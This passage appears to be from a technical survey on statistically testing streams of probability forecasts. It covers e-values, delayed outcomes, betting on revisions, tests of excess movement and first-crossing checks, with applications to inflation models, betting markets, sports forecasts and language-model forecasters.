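Being able to check the results at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. The e-value test needs about 200 questions for an 80 per cent chance of reaching an e-value of 20, while a one-sided z test with a fixed sample size would need about 140. But the e-value test often ends much sooner, and if it has not ended after 200 questions, the analyst can continue it.

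A poor choice of λ weakens the test more. In this example, the evidence grows only if the true frequency is below 0.651. At 0.65 it would hardly change, and at 0.8 it would shrink, although the forecasts would be as far off as at 0.6. A tester can hedge by splitting the starting capital between strategies, such as one that bets on 0.6 and one that bets on 0.8, and adding up the resulting capital. The total still satisfies Ville's inequality.

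One can also learn λ from the outcomes so far, as long as each value is fixed before the outcome it applies to. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) estimate the calibration curve by isotonic regression on the earlier data and bet on that estimate. In theory their test can detect essentially any kind of miscalibration. A practical version detected slight miscalibration in samples of realistic size, but it had less power than the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test in a standard simulation. Kumon, Li, Takemura and Takeuchi (2012, listed on the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers* page) chose their bets by logistic regression and did well against the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain forecasts.

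### Fifty steps with one outcome

Suppose a forecaster keeps the forecast for a single question at 0.7 for 50 steps, and 0.7 is the correct probability. An analyst who treats every step as a new forecast multiplies 50 factors when the question resolves. The product is 0.857⁵⁰, or about 0.0004, if the answer is yes, and 1.333⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million, if it is no.

The answer is no with probability 0.3, so a correct forecaster has a 30 per cent chance of being rejected after one question, on evidence that would normally be considered far more than decisive. After two such questions the chance is 51 per cent, since a no on either is enough. Rejection does not require all 50 steps, because multiplying eleven copies of the factor for a no already gives 23.7.

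Ville's inequality does not apply here because it requires each factor to average at most 1 given the factors before it, and the first factor reveals the outcome and so determines all the others. The expected value of the product is about 530,000 instead of 1. In a real stream the forecasts change, so the factors are not identical, but they still share an outcome, and their errors are positively correlated.

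Vovk (2023) gives a similar warning about decisions in *The diachronic Bayesian*. Suppose someone must guess at every step whether the same final event will happen, and its probability is 0.4. The best guess is always no. But with probability 0.4 the event happens, and all of those guesses are wrong, while someone who always guessed yes is right every time. A good forecast may not beat a bad one, however many steps there are, because a single event decides whether every guess is right.

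### One factor per question, or an average

The simplest fix is to use one factor per question, taken from a checkpoint chosen in advance. Each question from the forecaster who stayed at 0.7 then contributes a factor of either 0.857 or 1.333, as in the earlier example.

An analyst can use more of the stream by averaging the factors within a question instead of multiplying them. If the forecasts are calibrated, each factor has an expected value of 1, and so does their average, however strongly the factors depend on each other. Averaging adds nothing for the question held at 0.7 if λ stays the same, because all 50 factors are equal. It is more useful when the suspected error changes over time. For example, the stated chances of success that Lin and colleagues collected from a language model were too low at the first step and too high from the third. An analyst who expected this pattern could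 make λ positive early and negative later.

The analyst has to fix the number of factors in the average beforehand. If a question resolves early, each missing checkpoint counts as a factor of 1, as though the analyst had placed no bet. Dividing by the number of forecasts actually made would bring back the bias from early resolution.

Factors from different questions can be multiplied only if each factor averages at most 1 given the results of the earlier questions. This holds if the questions are unrelated, or if the forecaster stated each probability after the previous question had resolved. Ten questions about one election, all forecast in the same week, would recreate the 50-step problem on a smaller scale. The analyst can average the factors within such a group, or bet on one question at a time. In the second approach, when a question resolves, the analyst places a bet using the current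 forecast for another open question and holds it until that outcome is known.

### When the outcomes arrive late

Rolling forecasts have a milder form of this problem. Each forecast has its own outcome, but forecasts with overlapping lead times can have linked errors, so one can't simply multiply all the factors.

When outcomes arrive h periods after the forecasts, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, split the forecasts into h sequences. For a delay of five days, the first sequence contains the forecasts for days 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second contains those for days 2, 7, 12 and so on. Within a sequence, each outcome is known by the time of the next forecast, so they can multiply the e-values, which measure evidence against calibration. The h products may depend on each other, so they average them.

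This average is a valid e-value on any date fixed in advance. It does not satisfy Ville's inequality, however, because an outcome in one sequence can give away something about a bet that is still open in another. Arnold and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this:

- Having decided to stop, the analyst waits for the outstanding forecasts to resolve and includes their factors, good or bad.
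- The analyst takes the highest value that each product has reached so far, averages these, and divides by e · ln h, where e is 2.718. The result may be compared with the usual threshold at any time.
- The analyst reduces the evidence by the most that the outstanding bets could lose. This can be very conservative if any of them could lose nearly everything.

Dividing by e · ln h raises the threshold from 20 to about 87 for a delay of five days. For forecasts twelve months ahead, it raises the threshold of a test with a 1 per cent error rate from 100 to 675. The splitting slows the test more, since each product receives a new factor only once every h periods. In the example of 0.7 against 0.6, a product takes about 198 factors to reach 87. At one factor every five days, that is 990 days, compared with 133 for next-day forecasts. The average can reach the threshold sooner if one product grows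 faster than the others.

Some loss is unavoidable when outcomes are delayed. Vovk (2025), in *A law of large numbers for predicting several steps ahead*, proved that the sum of the errors can grow like √(KN) when a forecaster predicts N outcomes K steps ahead, compared with √N for predictions one step ahead. This happens, for example, when outcomes come in blocks of K identical ones and the forecaster has to predict a whole block before seeing any of it, so that the N outcomes contain only N/K independent ones.

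Grob and colleagues applied the method to monthly forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, made 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Each forecast was a whole distribution, so they checked where actual inflation fell within it. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. For comparison, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of this property on the complete sample.

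For forecasts one month ahead, tracking the evidence over time revealed errors that did not show up in the full-sample test. A model that summarises many economic series by a few common factors had a full-sample p-value of 0.97 for the United States, which looks like excellent calibration. But the evidence against calibration reached around 10,000 during the 1990s, when the model's distributions were too wide. They were too narrow in the early 2000s, and the two errors roughly cancelled over the full period. For the euro area, the same model had a p-value of 0.815. The evidence stayed near 1 for most of the sample, then began rising in late 2022 and reached about 10 million as the model underestimated its uncertainty after the inflation shock.

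The e-value for the American forecasts fell in the early 2000s even though the forecasts were still miscalibrated. The method had learned from past errors to bet that the forecast distributions were too wide, so it lost money when they became too narrow. A falling e-value therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has improved. The earlier peak still counts as evidence of miscalibration, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest value ever reached.

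The loss of power was visible at longer horizons. The evidence against a simple model that predicts no change in inflation weakened as the horizon grew, while the standard test gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.005 for the American data. The standard test may be partly wrong here, because it assumes independent errors and forecasts several months ahead overlap. The euro area had 175 monthly forecasts to evaluate, so each of the twelve products had at most 15 factors at the longest horizon. Large faults were still detectable, and evidence of up to 10³⁶ accumulated against the American twelve-month forecasts from a family of models whose distributions were much too narrow. Most of that evidence came from the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

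### Betting on the revisions

For a stream about a fixed event, one need not wait for the outcome at all. Take two checkpoints of one question and average their factors, with a stake of λ on the first and −λ on the second. The outcome drops out:

½[1 + λ(Y − p₁)] + ½[1 − λ(Y − p₂)] = 1 + ½λ(p₂ − p₁).

The remaining bet is on the revision, and its result is known as soon as the forecaster states p₂. Vovk's *The diachronic Bayesian* describes such bets in terms of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and whose price is always the current forecast. The bettor buys the ticket at one forecast and sells it at the next. Vovk's *Logic of subjective probability* compares this to futures contracts, which traders settle at each day's price long before the final delivery.

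With many open questions, the analyst records all the forecasts on each date and chooses a stake λᵢ for every question. When the next forecasts arrive, the factor for that date is

1 + Σ λᵢ Δpᵢ,

where Δpᵢ is the revision to question i. If a question has resolved in the meantime, its outcome, 1 or 0, takes the place of the new forecast. New questions can join the test on any date. The factors for successive dates multiply, and Ville's inequality applies to the product without a penalty for delay.

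The largest possible losses across all forecasts must add up to no more than 1 on any date, so that no value can be negative. A positive stake λ loses at most λp, if the forecast p falls to 0, and a negative stake loses at most |λ|(1 − p), if the forecast rises to 1.

Links between questions do not invalidate this test. Under sequential calibration, every revision has an expected value of zero given what is known on the date of the bet, and expected values add even when the revisions are related. Ten questions that depend on one election act like one larger bet. The test also avoids the 50-step false alarm, because every revision is zero and every factor is 1 while the forecast stays at 0.7. Only the last step contributes a different factor, either 0.857 or 1.333.

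Such bets can reveal a forecaster's miscalibration before any question has resolved. Suppose, as before, that a forecaster says 0.7 or 0.3 on the first day and 0.5 on the second. A gambler who notices the pattern can stake the full −3.33 on each 0.7 and the full 3.33 on each 0.3. Each revision to 0.5 then multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.67, so it stands at 21 after six such questions, one after another. Six questions open on the same two days would multiply the capital by 1.67 only once, because they would have to share one day's limit on losses. A gambler who staked half as much would need eleven successive questions to reach 21.

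This test can reject a forecaster who is calibrated on each day taken separately and whose reliability diagram correctly shows this. A rejection therefore does not mean that events given a probability of 0.7 happen more or less often than 70 per cent of the time. The test is of sequential calibration against one shared set of information, which requires each forecast to be right given everything that the gambler may use on that date, including the forecasts and outcomes of all the other questions. This requirement remains even if every λ is constant, because the capital at stake on Thursday depends on what happened to every question up to Wednesday. If those events help to predict Thursday's revisions, the average value of the product can exceed the permitted limit.

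A human forecaster who follows all the questions can reasonably be held to this standard. But when a language model answers each question from a fresh prompt, that prompt may not include its other forecasts or the outcomes of earlier questions. If the outcome of a question about an election makes the revision of another forecast predictable, the test will penalize the model for not using a result that was missing from its prompt. The researcher can include earlier outcomes and forecasts in every prompt, or report the rejection as a fault of the whole setup, including the prompts.

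The recording times matter for the same reason. Suppose the researcher asks half the questions at noon and half at midnight, but enters them all under one date. Afternoon news will already have moved the midnight forecasts, but it won't move the noon forecasts until the next day. A gambler could profit from that lag even if every forecast was perfect when the model produced it. The researcher should therefore ask all the open questions with the same information cutoff, and fix the stakes for the next date before any of the new answers come in.

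## Testing whether the revisions themselves are justified

Betting on a forecaster's revisions can reveal faults in them before any question resolves, but the bettor has to guess beforehand what the forecaster is doing wrong. An analyst with a set of recorded forecast streams can instead estimate the fault from those records. The revisions may follow a predictable pattern, or they may be too large or too small for the uncertainty they remove.

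### Predicting the next revision

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus called a forecast of a fixed event weakly efficient if nobody could reduce its expected error by using only the earlier forecasts. Regnier applies the same condition to probabilities. If it holds, revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. One can check this with a regression over many streams:

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = a + b(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + error.

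The intercept a measures a general drift, and b measures whether revisions tend to continue or reverse. Suppose a forecaster of the coin question starts at 0.5 but moves half the way to the right probability after each toss. After a head, the forecast goes to 0.594 instead of 0.6875. The next revision averages +0.047, half the previous one, so b is 0.5. A forecaster who moves one and a half times as far as the evidence justifies goes to 0.781 after a head. The next revision then averages −0.141, so b is −0.5. A positive b therefore suggests underreaction to news, while a negative b suggests overreaction or random scatter in the forecasts.

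The current forecast can take the place of the last revision:

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = a + b·pₜ + error.

A negative slope b means that high forecasts tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The excitable forecaster, who says 0.9 or 0.1 after the first toss and gives the exact probability after the second, has a slope of −0.53. A timid forecaster, who says 0.6 or 0.4 after the first toss and the exact probability after the second, has a slope of +0.88. But the slope would also be positive if the first forecast was right and the second was too extreme. Because the sign doesn't show which forecast was wrong, you need outcomes to find out.

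Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, extend the regression to any set of earlier forecasts, whose coefficients should all be zero. They also recommend plotting the later forecast against the earlier one. The points should scatter around the diagonal, no matter how far apart the two checkpoints are.

Ordinary significance tests on these regressions reject rational forecasts too often because revisions vary so much in size. A forecast near 0 or 1 usually moves very little, and one near 0.5 can jump just before the question resolves. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) simulated sets of 100 rational forecast streams and applied a standard test of the correlation between successive revisions. The test rejected rationality in 67 per cent of the sets instead of the expected 5 per cent, and two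 standard tests that use several earlier revisions rejected it in every set. Standard errors that allow for unequal variances largely solve this problem. If the same news moves forecasts on several questions, the analyst also has to resample groups of linked questions.

The file must include questions that resolved both ways. A file containing only the storms that hit would show rising forecasts even for a perfect forecaster, because it would leave out the streams that fell to 0. For example, the forecasts for New York before Hurricane Sandy rose at every revision, which looks like a strong trend, but any stream that starts at 0.14 and ends at 1 has to rise by 0.86 in total.

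Regnier's later article, *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, tested the US National Hurricane Center's wind forecasts and a set of statistical election forecasts, and found evidence that both could improve without new predictors. A forecaster can make a predictable revision in advance, which improves the earlier forecast if the later ones are sound.

### How far a forecast should move

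People often complain that a forecast jumps around too much. Testing that complaint requires knowing how much movement the news could justify, even when nobody recorded the news.

Movement is the sum of the squared revisions in a stream. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome if p is right. It is 0.25 at even odds and zero at 0 or 1. For a single revision, algebra gives

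(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)] = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

The left side is the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, the forecaster already knows 2pₜ − 1 at time t, and the expected value of pₜ − pₜ₊₁ is zero under sequential calibration. The right side therefore has an expected value of zero, so the expected squared revision equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Because this holds at every step, it also holds for the totals over any stretch of a stream. Over a whole stream that starts at p₀ and ends at the outcome, the expected movement (the sum of squared revisions) is p₀(1 − p₀).

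The exact forecasts for five coin tosses show the two sides agreeing at every step.

| Toss | Average uncertainty before | Average uncertainty after | Fall | Average squared revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2148 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |
| 2 | 0.2148 | 0.1797 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |
| 3 | 0.1797 | 0.1406 | 0.0391 | 0.0391 |
| 4 | 0.1406 | 0.0938 | 0.0469 | 0.0469 |
| 5 | 0.0938 | 0 | 0.0938 | 0.0938 |
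| Total | | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the third toss, for example, the forecast moves by 0.125 if the first two tosses matched and by 0.25 if they differed. The squares are 0.0156 and 0.0625, which average 0.0391.

The identity depends on squaring the revisions. The sum of their absolute sizes has no such limit, because a rational forecast can move up and down in very many tiny steps.

One can also follow the total while questions are still open. Foster and Stine show that the movement so far plus the current uncertainty is a martingale, so its average stays at its starting value. After two heads the sum is 0.070 + 0.109 = 0.180, and after a head and a tail it is 0.070 + 0.25 = 0.320. The average is still 0.25.

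Individual streams vary widely around the expected value. In the coin example, total movement is 0.086 when the first three tosses match and 0.445 when the score is tied after both the second and fourth tosses. The Sandy forecasts moved by 0.206, compared with an expected 0.120. Across seven points, including the outcome, the website FiveThirtyEight's 2012 forecasts of a Republican Senate majority moved by 0.115, compared with an expected 0.244. Given how much single streams vary, neither difference is evidence of a fault in the forecasts.

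A single stream can still be strong evidence that a forecaster is not rational if its total movement is large enough. Movement is never negative, and for a rational forecaster who starts at even odds it averages 0.25, so it can reach 5 at most 5 per cent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a cutoff of about 2.07 gives the same guarantee, and their numerical work suggests that about 1.31 would be enough. There is no such cutoff for too little movement, because a rational forecast may, half of the time, climb from 0.5 to 1 in thousands of tiny steps with almost no total movement. This happens when a candidate will win unless a scandal breaks, and each quiet day makes a scandal slightly less likely.

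### Testing for excess movement

With many streams, Augenblick and Rabin calculate the excess xᵢ for every revision, which is the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty. They then test whether its average is zero:

z = x̄ / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the n excesses. The test relies on a normal approximation, which can fail when all the revisions are tiny. From simulations, they suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3. A dozen complete streams that start at even odds should supply about that much.

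Dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction gives the size of the fault. A ratio of 1.2 means 20 per cent more movement than the uncertainty reduction justifies. In the coin example, total movement has a standard deviation of 0.145 per stream, so about 70 questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent excess. Streams with rare, large jumps require more questions.

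The right side of the identity shows that the excess is positive when a forecast moves towards 0.5 and negative when it moves away. A positive average therefore means that forecasts revert to the middle too often. If the average revision from p is b(p − 0.5), the average excess is −2b(p − 0.5)². The test of size is thus a test of whether revisions are predictable, with the centre fixed at 0.5. Revisions that start at exactly 0.5 always have zero excess, so the test can't detect bias in them.

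This makes the test good at finding some faults but poor at finding others. Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 streams from forecasters who gave each new signal 20 per cent too much weight. The movement test detected the fault 62 per cent of the time, and a regression on the last revision detected it 14 per cent of the time. For forecasters who gradually forgot earlier evidence, the figures were 70 and 24 per cent. But when forecasters updated correctly from a wrong starting point of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the movement test detected the fault only 6 per cent of the time, while a simple test of whether revisions average zero detected it 52 per cent of the time.

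Movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, can reveal a fault even when forecasts are calibrated at every moment. If a forecaster says 0.7 or 0.3 on the first day and always 0.5 on the second, the squared changes are 0.04 between the two days and 0.25 from the second day to the outcome. They total 0.29, but the starting uncertainty, 0.7 × 0.3, justifies only 0.21.

### Forecasters, a baseball website and a betting market

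Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts.

| Source | Events | Probabilities | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.046 |

The 3,408 people in the first row moved their forecasts 20 per cent too much. This excess is about four standard errors from zero, even after allowing for their reacting to the same few hundred events. Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait, since among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year.

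FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning from the results of similar situations in about ten years of past games. Its forecasts moved too little, by a small but statistically clear margin. Old data would have this effect if the game has changed. For example, if teams with a certain late lead used to win 90 per cent of the time and now always win, the forecast stays at 0.9 when it should already be at 1. Augenblick and Rabin also point out that the method can lose information from earlier in the game, because it looks up only the current situation and not how the game arrived there.

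The excess on Betfair comes largely from very small trades. Excluding trades below 1 per cent of the average volume lowers the ratio to 1.012. American football is an exception, with a ratio of 1.16 even after this filter.

Foster and Stine found excess movement in two basketball models that they built from the score at 15-second intervals in professional games. The first model treated a five-point lead as equally informative in the first minute and the last, so it overreacted to early scores. The second gave the score more weight as the game went on. It was less volatile, but in a test season of 1,161 games its forecasts still moved more than they should. Foster and Stine then applied a *martingale filter*, a correction that uses only the model's own forecasts. Since they labelled the two teams at random, the right average movement was 0.25, and the 95 per cent interval for the filtered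 forecasts' average movement was 0.243 to 0.254. The average squared error fell by only 0.0009, and the filter occasionally produced values outside the range from 0 to 1.

The method also works for forecasts of quantities, such as the demand for a product. The analyst picks a threshold and turns each forecast distribution into the probability that the final value will fall below it. If the threshold for each product is the 75th percentile of its first forecast, every stream starts at 0.75 and has an expected movement of 0.1875. The analyst can then average the movement across products that sell in very different amounts.

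### Weak news and strong news

An overall ratio near 1 can result from opposite errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, first looked for such errors in an experiment where they knew the right answers. A computer drew a card from one of two equally likely decks, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades, and 500 people estimated the chance that it came from a particular deck. If diamonds make up 70 per cent of that deck and 30 per cent of the other, drawing a diamond should raise the estimate from 50 to 70 per cent.

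People underreacted when the correct probability was above about 64 per cent and overreacted when it was lower. They treated the weakest signals as if they were about twice as strong as they were. The researchers' explanation is that people perceive a signal's strength imprecisely, so they treat it as closer to moderate than it is.

Nobody can measure the strength of each piece of news in a real market, but news usually becomes more informative as the end approaches. Augenblick and colleagues therefore divided more than 20,000 sports events on Betfair into 24 time periods and regressed average price movement on the average fall in uncertainty. Rational prices would give a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. All five sports had a positive constant and a slope below 1, from 0.81 for basketball to 0.95 for hockey. For probabilities inferred from S&P 500 options, the slope was 0.68. Prices moved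 too much early on, when little news was arriving, and mostly too little near the end.

Random noise in prices could explain the early excess, because it adds movement without reducing uncertainty. It cannot explain the late shortfall, because independent noise never makes measured movement too small. The evidence for underreaction to strong news is therefore harder to dismiss than the evidence for overreaction to weak news. But time to resolution is only a proxy for the strength of the news, and other features of a market may also change as resolution approaches.

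### What a pass leaves open

A forecaster who says 0.9 on every question and never revises has no predictable revisions and no excess movement. The tests can detect any miscalibration here only if the outcome is added as the last point in the stream. If 60 per cent of the events happen, the average squared final revision is 0.33, but uncertainty falls by only 0.09.

For this last step the excess is (2p − 1)(p − Y), the same quantity that Spiegelhalter's calibration test adds up. Including the outcome therefore also tests calibration, though like Spiegelhalter's test it cannot detect miscalibration in forecasts of exactly 0.5. It also changes how large a fault appears. Most of the people forecasting world events did not enter a final 0 or 1 once the answer was known. When Augenblick and Rabin added it for them, the movement ratio fell from 1.32 to 1.20, because the final steps removed much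 uncertainty.

The coin forecaster who stops watching after the first toss passes every test that uses only the forecasts and outcomes. If the analyst has other information that was available at the time, such as a market price or a poll, the analyst can add it to the regression as another predictor. The coin forecaster would fail if the regression included the later tosses.

Early overreaction and late underreaction can cancel out, as they nearly did on Betfair, so it is also worth repeating the tests separately for different periods and ranges of probability, and correcting for the number of tests.

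### How sampling noise imitates overreaction

Suppose each of a language model's forecasts is the right probability plus independent sampling noise with a standard deviation of σ. Each revision contains the noise of two forecasts, so its expected square rises by 2σ². With σ = 0.05, that adds 0.005 per revision and 0.25 over 50 revisions, which is as much as the total movement expected from correct forecasts on a question that starts at even odds. The model's movement ratio would then be about 2, even though its forecasts are right apart from the noise.

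Noise also biases the regressions, because it makes forecasts reverse even without news. When the right probabilities have a variance of V across questions, the expected slope on the current forecast is

−σ² / (V + σ²)

instead of zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, so that V = 0.04, noise of 0.05 gives a slope of −0.06 and noise of 0.1 gives −0.20. In a regression on the last revision, a model that receives no news at all has a slope of −0.5. Noise can therefore look like overreaction, and it can hide real underreaction by cancelling a positive slope.

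Noise in human forecasts seems less of a problem. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that measurement error would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 near even odds to produce the 20 per cent excess in their panel, and they consider that much error implausible. They found that rounding to the nearest 5 per cent usually had little effect, but rounding to the nearest 10 per cent raised the ratio to 1.09 in one simulation.

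An analyst can measure a language model's noise by taking several samples at each checkpoint with the same prompt and information. Averaging K samples divides the noise variance by K, so four samples reduce the extra movement in the 50-revision example from 0.25 to about 0.06. To remove the rest, the analyst can estimate σ² from the spread of the samples and subtract 2σ²/K from each squared revision. Noise also lowers the average of p(1 − p) by σ²/K, so the uncertainty calculation needs a correction too.

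Splitting the samples into two groups, A and B, avoids these corrections. One group supplies the current forecast and the other supplies the revision:

excess = (2pᴬₜ − 1)(pᴮₜ − pᴮₜ₊₁)

slope = Cov(pᴬₜ, pᴮₜ₊₁ − pᴮₜ) / Cov(pᴬₜ, pᴮₜ).

The noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B, so it does not bias the average excess or the numerator of the slope. The analyst can then swap the groups and average the two results.

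The samples must not share random variation that could affect the test. If the model searches the web before each forecast and all the samples use the same search results, they share the chance variation in that search. If the next prompt includes an earlier forecast, the researcher should draw the samples from separate copies of the same history, then generate one extra answer to carry forward and exclude it from the test.

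Using fewer checkpoints also reduces the noise, and the identity still holds as long as the checkpoints are fixed in advance. Five revisions would add only 0.025 of noise, but the test would miss shorter-lived overreactions. If users will see only a single sample, its noise is a defect in the forecasts they receive. The analyst should then report the uncorrected result alongside the corrected one, which shows how the model responds to news once the noise is removed.

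### Does reasoning push a model further in the same direction?

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) regressed changes in a language model's expressed belief on its initial belief, and called the slope the Martingale Score. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since surpassed by newer models. The models reasoned about forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted on a Reddit debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1, because the models did not state probabilities themselves.

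When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step of reasoning on the forecasting questions, 0.086 on the scientific papers and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. With a slope of 0.037, a difference of 0.5 between a model's beliefs about two questions grows by about 0.02 with each step. Instructions to think critically barely reduced the slope. When two copies of a model debated each other about the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

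He et al. interpret a positive slope as belief entrenchment, meaning that the model's reasoning pushes it further toward its first opinion. But the slope would also be positive if the first opinion was too cautious and the reasoning corrected it. The measurement method could also produce a positive slope, since the first lines of an argument often sound noncommittal even when the conclusion is already clear. Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive results, because they would lower the slope. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters.

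The score can be calculated without outcomes, but He and colleagues used outcomes to check what it means. On the forecasting questions, combinations with a slope near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 0.5, while those with a slope of about 0.04 scored worse than 0.25. This suggests that a higher slope reflects entrenchment rather than helpful correction, but the evidence is only a correlation across setups, some of which told the model to stick to its first opinion. Their paper contains contradictory statements about whether there was any such link for the scientific papers.

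### Drift when nothing new arrives

A model's earlier answers can change its later ones even when it is given no new argument. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with earlier answers kept in the prompt. They read the probability of every option directly from the model, so sampling noise in stated numbers did not affect the measurement.

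With no news, the average probabilities should stay where they started. In an example with Llama, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Adding five independently sampled answers to the prompt at the start removed most of this drift, as did training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

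Stability did not guarantee calibration either. Measured against the correct answers, Llama's expected calibration error fell from 0.176 to 0.128 with the five added answers on one set of general-knowledge questions. On a set of common-sense questions, the error rose from 0.127 to 0.197, although accuracy improved from 50 to 78 per cent. That accuracy was no better than the model achieved when asked once in the usual way.

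Researchers who keep earlier forecasts in a model's prompt can run a similar control by repeating the question several times with no new information and measuring the average revision. Any drift comes from the repetition, and without the control it would look like a response to the news.

### Do models move enough when there is news?

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test from 1,613 pairs, each containing a Metaculus question and a news article. They used new comments on a question as a sign that something had happened, then searched for the article from the preceding week that best matched the comment. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each question with and without the article. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast,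 which they took as the right response.

The models and the community agreed on the direction (up, down or no change) in only 21 to 35 per cent of cases, although the paper's abstract describes the models as often getting the direction right. Agreement was higher, at up to 49 per cent, when the models were asked directly whether the news should raise or lower the forecast. Giving the two larger reasoning models all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, reduced agreement.

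The scale may explain part of the poor result. The models gave their forecasts as whole numbers from 1 to 10, while the main comparison counted even the smallest change in the community's forecast as a movement. A model usually could not report a rise of two percentage points, even if that was the correct revision. The models also saw only a headline and a short excerpt, and the community may have been reacting to other information. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little to news, but their test supports this only for small models prompted in this way.

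Treating human forecasts as the truth lets one judge a revision without waiting for the outcome, and one surprising outcome does not make a sensible revision look wrong. But a model that understood the news better than the crowd would score worse for it. The 20 per cent excess movement among individual forecasters suggests that crowds might also react wrongly.

Once the questions have resolved, the analyst can test the response to news without a human benchmark by regressing the remaining error, Y − pₜ, on the revision, pₜ − pₜ₋₁. For a sequentially calibrated forecaster, the slope is zero. A positive slope means the model moved too little, since events whose forecasts had just risen happened more often than the new forecasts implied. A negative slope means it moved too far. Here too, sampling noise makes the slope more negative, so the error and the revision should be computed from separate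 groups of samples.

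## Judging a forecast by its highest point or a threshold it crossed

People who complain about a changing forecast usually pick out one number, such as a 95 per cent probability for an event that did not happen. Whether that number counts against the forecaster depends on how the critic chose it. An observer can tell right away when a forecast first reaches 95 per cent, but cannot know which forecast was the highest until the stream ends. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) notes that traditional martingale methods do not cover the time of the final maximum, because it depends on the future.

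The exact forecasts of a majority of heads in five coin tosses show the difference. When the first two tosses are heads, the forecast reaches 0.875, and 87.5 per cent of these runs end with a majority of heads. But among runs whose highest forecast before the last toss was 0.875, only half do. In these runs the third and fourth tosses must have been tails, since another head would have raised the forecast to 1, so heads and tails are tied before the last toss. Anyone who judged these forecasts by their peaks would wrongly call them overconfident.

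### The first time a forecast reaches a level

Suppose an analyst picks a level x in advance and records each stream's forecast the first time it is at or above x, or records nothing if the question resolves before that happens. *Optional stopping* is the principle that such a rule cannot make a sequentially calibrated forecaster look biased. The streams can be grouped by the time t at which they first cross x. An observer can identify each group at time t, so its average forecast should match how often its events happen. Because this is true of every group, the average gap between forecast and outcome across all first crossings should be zero.

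Forecasts often jump past the level x, so the comparison must use the forecast at the crossing rather than x. In the coin example, half of the runs reach 0.75 before the last toss, and their forecasts at that moment average 0.8125. The event happens in 81.25 per cent of these runs, so comparing that frequency with 0.75 would make exact forecasts look too low.

A similar result holds for experimenters who stop collecting data once the evidence looks strong. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) describes 40,000 simulated experiments by Rouder, each of which stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either of two hypotheses or after 25 samples. The stated odds stayed calibrated. But *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) explains that this is true on average over the prior beliefs behind the odds, and those beliefs may be wrong. Similarly, the gap at first crossings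 should be zero over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily within a group the analyst selects using information the forecaster lacked.

This check can detect faults that checking calibration at each moment separately would miss. The earlier forecaster, who says 0.7 or 0.3 on the first day and 0.5 on the second, is an example. Half of the streams first reach 0.5 or higher on the first day, when the forecast is 0.7, and the other half on the second day, when it is 0.5. The forecasts at these crossings average 0.6, but only half of the events happen.

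### ESPN's first crossings

Yeh and colleagues' counts of ESPN's near-certain forecasts are a check of this kind. The home team won 553 of the 555 games with a home-win forecast above 0.995, and one of the 343 games with a forecast below 0.005. If the forecasts were calibrated, the home team would on average lose at most 2.8 games in the first group and win at most 1.7 in the second.

These counts are too small to rule out a modest fault. Two losses in 555 games are compatible with a true loss rate from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. The check is also a weak test of less extreme forecasts. The deliberately flawed model that ignored home advantage did just as well, because the score had usually settled the game by the time the forecast was close to 0 or 1. The home team won 587 of the 589 games with a forecast above 0.995 and none of the 374 with a forecast below 0.005.

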